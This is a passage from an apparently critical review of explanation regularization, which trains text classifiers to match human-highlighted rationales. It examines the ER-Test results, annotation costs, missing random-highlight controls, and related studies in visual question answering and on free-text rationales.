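|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.84 | 71.84 | 71.84 |
| 10 minutes | 68.17 | 73.82 | 65.00 |
| 30 minutes | 68.74 | 72.15 | 65.22 |
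| 5 hours | 71.58 | 72.40 | 74.48 |
| 24 hours | 71.56 | 73.39 | 70.67 |
| 48 hours | 77.12 | 73.39 | 78.74 |

With no extra annotation the model scores 71.84, about the same as with thirty minutes of highlighting (72.15) or 24 hours of labelling (71.56). The standard deviations of these three scores are between 4.38 and 8.78. The ten-minute results also show how noisy the scores are. Ten minutes of annotation adds at most about a dozen labels to the original 1,000, yet consistency falls by almost four points, and by almost seven when the new examples have both labels and highlights. Joshi and colleagues attribute such dips to differences between the new annotators and the original ones, but so few examples could hardly have that much effect.

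After 48 hours of annotation, labelling scores 77.12 and highlighting 73.39, and doing both scores slightly higher than labelling alone. Highlighting could not have kept up because no text was left to highlight. On the SST development set, labelling was already ahead at 24 hours, with an accuracy of 92.42, compared with 91.23 for 30 minutes of highlighting and 91.00 for no extra annotation.

The functional tests cannot settle this question. Joshi and colleagues report that 30 minutes is by far the best labelling budget on these tests, but all 17 failure rates in the 30-minute column, and their standard deviations, are identical to those for IxG+MAE in the main experiment. That model was trained on all of SST with highlights, so someone probably copied the wrong column.

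In ER-Test, labelling and highlighting together took 1.87 times as long as labelling alone. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, found that highlighting about doubled the time people needed to annotate film reviews. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, found a ratio of about 2.5 when 332 people each annotated ten film reviews. They suggest that rationales are worth collecting if they help more than having 2.5 times as much labelled data.

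However, the extra time needed to give a rationale depends on the task and the annotator's experience. Kutlu, in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, analysed more than 10,000 judgments of how relevant web pages were to a search. Once workers had some practice, giving a rationale took them almost no extra time.

Sullivan and colleagues also found that people agree much less about highlights than about labels. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was close to 1 for labels but only about 0.3 for highlights. The typical participant marked about 12% of the words, but some marked only a few and others a third of the text. When people had to click each word instead of dragging across a phrase, the typical share fell to about 5%. ER treats every unmarked word as unimportant, so training on one person's highlights can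 teach a model to ignore words that another person, or the same person using a different interface, would have marked.

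## Does agreement with human rationales cause the gains?

The case for ER is an argument with four premises:

1. The words people highlight matter on other datasets too, not only on the training data.
2. The ER loss makes machine rationales match the highlights.
3. A model whose rationales match the highlights relies on the highlighted words.
4. Relying on those words makes the model more accurate on OOD data.

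If any of these is false, ER may still improve accuracy, but for a different reason. For example, an extra loss term can help by reducing overfitting, which doesn't require humans to highlight rationales.

### The evidence in ER-Test

During training on SST with IxG and MAE, the criterion Joshi and colleagues favour for sentiment, the ER loss fell by only 1.29% from its highest point to its lowest. For example, if the average gap between machine scores and human marks had been 0.5 at its highest, it would have been about 0.494 at its lowest.

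| IxG criterion | Fall in ER loss | Accuracy on Movies (No-ER: 89.83) |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 47.97% | 84.50 |
| MSE | 18.35% | 90.00 |
| Huber | 16.67% | 91.83 |
| MAE | 1.29% | 95.50 |
| BCE | 0.90% | 92.00 |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each criterion measures the gap differently. Still, the models whose ER loss fell most did not gain the most.

The tests of the scaling factor γ allow a fairer comparison, since they all use MAE. At γ = 1, the loss hardly fell, and average accuracy on the three unseen sentiment datasets was 90.54, no better than No-ER's 90.87. That fits the argument for ER. But at γ = 10, the loss fell by 0.40% and accuracy was 94.07, as good as the 94.02 at γ = 100, where the loss fell three times as much. At γ = 1,000, the loss fell by 1.17%, almost as much as at γ = 100, yet accuracy was only 91.98.

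Joshi and colleagues also plotted accuracy on SST against the ER loss, with one point for each training epoch, and fitted a straight line. Accuracy was higher where the loss was lower, which they took as support for ER. With MAE as the criterion, however, R² was only 0.083 on the development set and 0.110 on the test set, so the ER loss accounted for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. For the other criteria, the figure ranged from 0.3% to 10%.

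Even this weak relationship may not be causal. Accuracy usually rises and the ER loss usually falls during training, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The accuracy was also measured in-distribution, where ER made little difference on SST.

### Do people highlight the words that matter?

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) gave a trained BERT model only the highlighted parts of each text. Accuracy rose from 68% to 74% on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset. It stayed about the same on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, and fell on e-SNLI.

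When they also trained the model on highlighted text, accuracy on e-SNLI rose to nearly 100%, but they attributed this to label leakage. The e-SNLI annotators had followed different highlighting instructions for each label, so the pattern of highlights could reveal the label. ER-Test trained its NLI models on these same highlights, which partly reflect the instructions as well as the meaning of the sentences.

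Even on MultiRC, the highlights sometimes misled the model. The published figures imply that removing the rest of the text corrected about 13% of the answers and made about 7% wrong. The advantage disappeared once Carton and colleagues removed about 40% of the highlighted words, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. They then changed the training to account for these problems, for example by penalizing missed words more heavily or ignoring unhelpful rationales. Accuracy rose by 3% on MultiRC but only 0.4% on e-SNLI. Their classifier sees only the words that a separate component selects, so these gains don't come from ER. But the difference in harm between missing and irrelevant words matters for ER, because MAE and MSE penalize both kinds of error equally.

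The SST rationales in ER-Test were probably derived by an algorithm rather than highlighted by people. ER-Test cites the same source for them as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), which describes the algorithm. People had rated the sentiment of each phrase in a sentence's grammatical tree, and the algorithm keeps a phrase if its score exceeds the scores of all its parts. The resulting rationales cover 46% of the words on average, so even a model that matched them perfectly would give high scores to almost half of each review.

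None of this directly tests whether the marked words matter on other datasets. The best evidence that they do is the gains from general word lists in ER-Test, but those gains were not statistically significant.

### Matching the highlights without relying on them

Ferreira and colleagues examined whether ER changes which words a classifier uses. They trained models with Attention, IxG and attention rollout, an extractor that combines attention weights from every layer. They then applied methods not used in training, including DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the whole model. If ER makes a model rely on the highlighted words, DecompX should also give those words higher scores.

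ER-Test trained the models in two ways. Joint training is ordinary ER. Constrained training first finds roughly how low the ER loss can go, then minimizes the task loss while keeping the ER loss close to that level.

The table shows agreement with the human rationales on SST as AUC, the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. Chance is 50, and perfect agreement is 100. The last two columns give macro F1, averaged over 15 seeds.

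| Training | AUC, extractor used in training (No-ER → ER) | AUC, DecompX | Movies | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-ER | | 57.5 | 91.01 | 94.41 |
| Joint, Attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.10 | 95.09 |
| Joint, rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 92.72 | 94.77 |
| Joint, IxG | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 91.11 | 94.72 |
| Constrained, Attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 90.59 | 94.52 |
| Constrained, rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.56 | 92.40 |
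| Constrained, IxG | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 75.80 | 88.99 |

Joint training with Attention made the machine rationales much more like the human ones, but DecompX showed almost no change in which words the model relied on. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the loss. Their Attention extractor uses only the top layer, and the lower layers have already mixed information from different words. A model could therefore match the human highlights better by giving "great" a high attention weight at the top, while still using information from "Nolan" that was mixed in lower down.

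With IxG and rollout, joint training hardly changed the rationales, which is consistent with the small fall in MAE loss in ER-Test. The models could match the highlights, as IxG reached an AUC of 84.3 after training on the ER loss alone. But the two losses conflicted, since giving the ER loss more weight lowered that loss and raised the task loss.

Only constrained training with rollout or IxG clearly made models rely more on the marked words, and those models did worse on all four OOD datasets, including IMDb and Amazon film and TV reviews. But joint training with rollout gained 1.71 points on Movies, even though the model's rationales barely changed.

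Ferreira and colleagues also compared individual training runs. A model's agreement with the highlights on SST did not predict its score on Movies. Neither did its agreement with highlights on the OOD reviews themselves, which they measured on Movies and on 50 Yelp reviews they had annotated.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that ER works by making models rely on the marked words. They don't rule out a benefit from a moderate increase in reliance. Constrained training with rollout or IxG also lowered scores on SST's own test set by about three points, so it seems to have damaged the classifier generally, not just its ability to generalize. The experiment covered only sentiment analysis and one pretrained model.

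### Results across tasks and models

Kamp and colleagues tested ER on a wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo on 14 classification tasks built from six datasets, with three seeds each, and used binary cross-entropy to push the last layer's attention weights towards the human rationales. ER raised the average F1 score on six tasks each for BERT and GPT-Neo, seven for Pythia and eight for ModernBERT. They then used a bootstrap test, which resamples the runs, to check whether each gain persisted. They found that 83% of BERT's improvements were consistent, but only 43% of Pythia's, 25% of ModernBERT's and none of GPT-Neo's.

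One result does look like the OOD gain expected from ER. The task was to recognize whether a sentence contains an argument, with different topics in training and testing. ER raised BERT's F1 score from 0.69 to about 0.79, a factor of 1.14, compared with a factor of 1.01 when the topics were the same. ER lowered the other three models' scores on the new topics.

On e-SNLI, BERT had an F1 score of 0.89 without ER and did no better with it. Although the extractors differ, this result adds to the suspicion that ER-Test's NLI gains partly make up for a poorly trained baseline, which scored only 76.18 out of 100.

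If ER works by directing a model to useful evidence, it should help more on tasks with more informative highlights. Kamp and colleagues also tested this, using sufficiency, the change in the model's confidence in the correct label when it sees only the highlighted words. A lower value means more informative highlights. For BERT, lower sufficiency values correlated moderately with larger gains from ER (−0.49), but with only six datasets the correlation was far from significant (p = 0.33). For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent.

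Closer agreement with human rationales can also leave accuracy unchanged. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), raising the weight of the attention loss from 0 to 100 brought the model's rationales closer to human ones, but its classification score stayed about the same.

### The missing control

To find out whether the content of the highlights matters, researchers can train another model on meaningless highlights. If that model improves as much as the one trained on human highlights, the human judgments did not cause the improvement. The experiments in ER-Test include no such control.

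*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) ran one on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. It studied two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to be sensitive to the parts of an image people consider relevant. The test set, VQA-CPv2, was designed to have different common answers from the training set, so a model that guesses from the question's wording does badly.

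| Training signal | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changed every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

These accuracies are averaged over five runs. Pointing the model to the wrong regions worked as well as pointing it to the right ones, and the differences between the four signals were not significant.

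Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss helped by making the model fit its training data less closely. With HINT, accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0 to 73.9. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, accuracy on new questions fell from 64.4 to 61.3. They then replaced the image annotations with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this penalty to just 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9.

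The same thing could have happened in ER-Test, where the ER loss also competes with the task loss. A good control would shuffle the human highlights within each sentence, keeping their number the same. If models trained on the shuffled highlights gained as much on Yelp and Movies, the original highlights would be unnecessary for those gains.

### What defenders of ER can reply

The best reply is that earlier methods used human highlights badly. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) also ran the random control on visual question answering, but got the opposite result. Its method improved accuracy on both in-distribution and OOD data, by up to 4.7 OOD points on one dataset, and random annotations did not produce the improvement.

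They added three objectives to a loss for agreement with human annotations. The model had to answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain when it saw only unimportant regions, and give unimportant regions little weight. They found that answers were more accurate when explanations were both human-like and faithful to the model's reasoning, but not when they were only human-like. On this view, Ferreira and colleagues found a fault in the extractors, and a more faithful extractor could make ER work as intended.

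This shows that human annotations can carry a useful signal. But two of the added objectives train the model on altered images, which ER does not do, so the result is not evidence that an agreement loss works on its own. Ying and colleagues also tested whether measures of correct reasoning, such as accuracy on the important regions alone, could predict OOD accuracy. These measures predicted it no better than in-distribution accuracy did.

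Defenders of ER can also blame noisy data. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many training and test questions concern objects missing from the image features given to the model. Directing the model's attention to the right object cannot help with those questions. A text classifier always receives the highlighted words, so it does not have this exact problem, but inconsistent or misleading highlights could similarly hide a benefit of ER.

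### Explanations written in sentences

Joshi and colleagues suggested future work on free-text rationales, which are explanations written in sentences. The studies below use no attribution loss, meaning that their training never compares the model's importance scores with a person's. They are therefore relevant to the general idea that models can learn from reasons, but not to whether ER works.

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained models to give a label and then explain it. They trained more than 700 models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, on NLI and commonsense questions. The explanation comes after the label, so it cannot help the model choose its answer at test time. Any benefit must come from training, as with ER.

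On NLI, explanations tended to make models more robust with few training examples and less robust with many. Results on the commonsense questions were more mixed. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones in the same family.

Ross and colleagues also ran the control that ER-Test lacks, by shuffling the explanations so that they no longer matched their examples. With BART-large and 1,000 NLI examples, the changes from a model trained without explanations were as follows:

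| Test | No explanations | Correct explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Examples edited by people (CAD) | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| Examples on which shortcuts fail | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| Misleading sentence structures (HANS) | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |

On three of the four tests, explanations helped only when they matched the example, so the benefit did not come only from giving the model more to learn. The kind of explanation also mattered. On commonsense questions, explanations of why the right answer was right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1.

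A model may also ignore an explanation in its input. In *PINTO* (2022), one model writes a rationale and another uses it to answer the question. Adding rationales to the second model's input did not always improve its answers. An extra training term designed to make its answers depend on the rationale improved results in-distribution and OOD.

Joshi's later paper *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) tested whether free-text rationales help people. Annotators answered a question, read the rationale for a related question, and answered again. The improvement in their answers measured how useful the rationale was, and reference rationales helped more than machine-written ones. A similar test could help pick out explanations worth training on, but the experiment did not examine whether models learn better from explanations chosen this way.

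More recent results on language models are also mixed. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on rationales sometimes made models less accurate and sometimes made them more reliable, depending on the task's difficulty. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) studied explanations in prompts, without training. Swapping explanations between examples from the same dataset had mixed effects, while taking them from a different dataset consistently lowered performance.

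The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' misbehaviour to about zero on a test built around fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. ER is meant to produce this kind of generalization. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits. However, the two training sets differed in more than whether they gave reasons, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the reasons.
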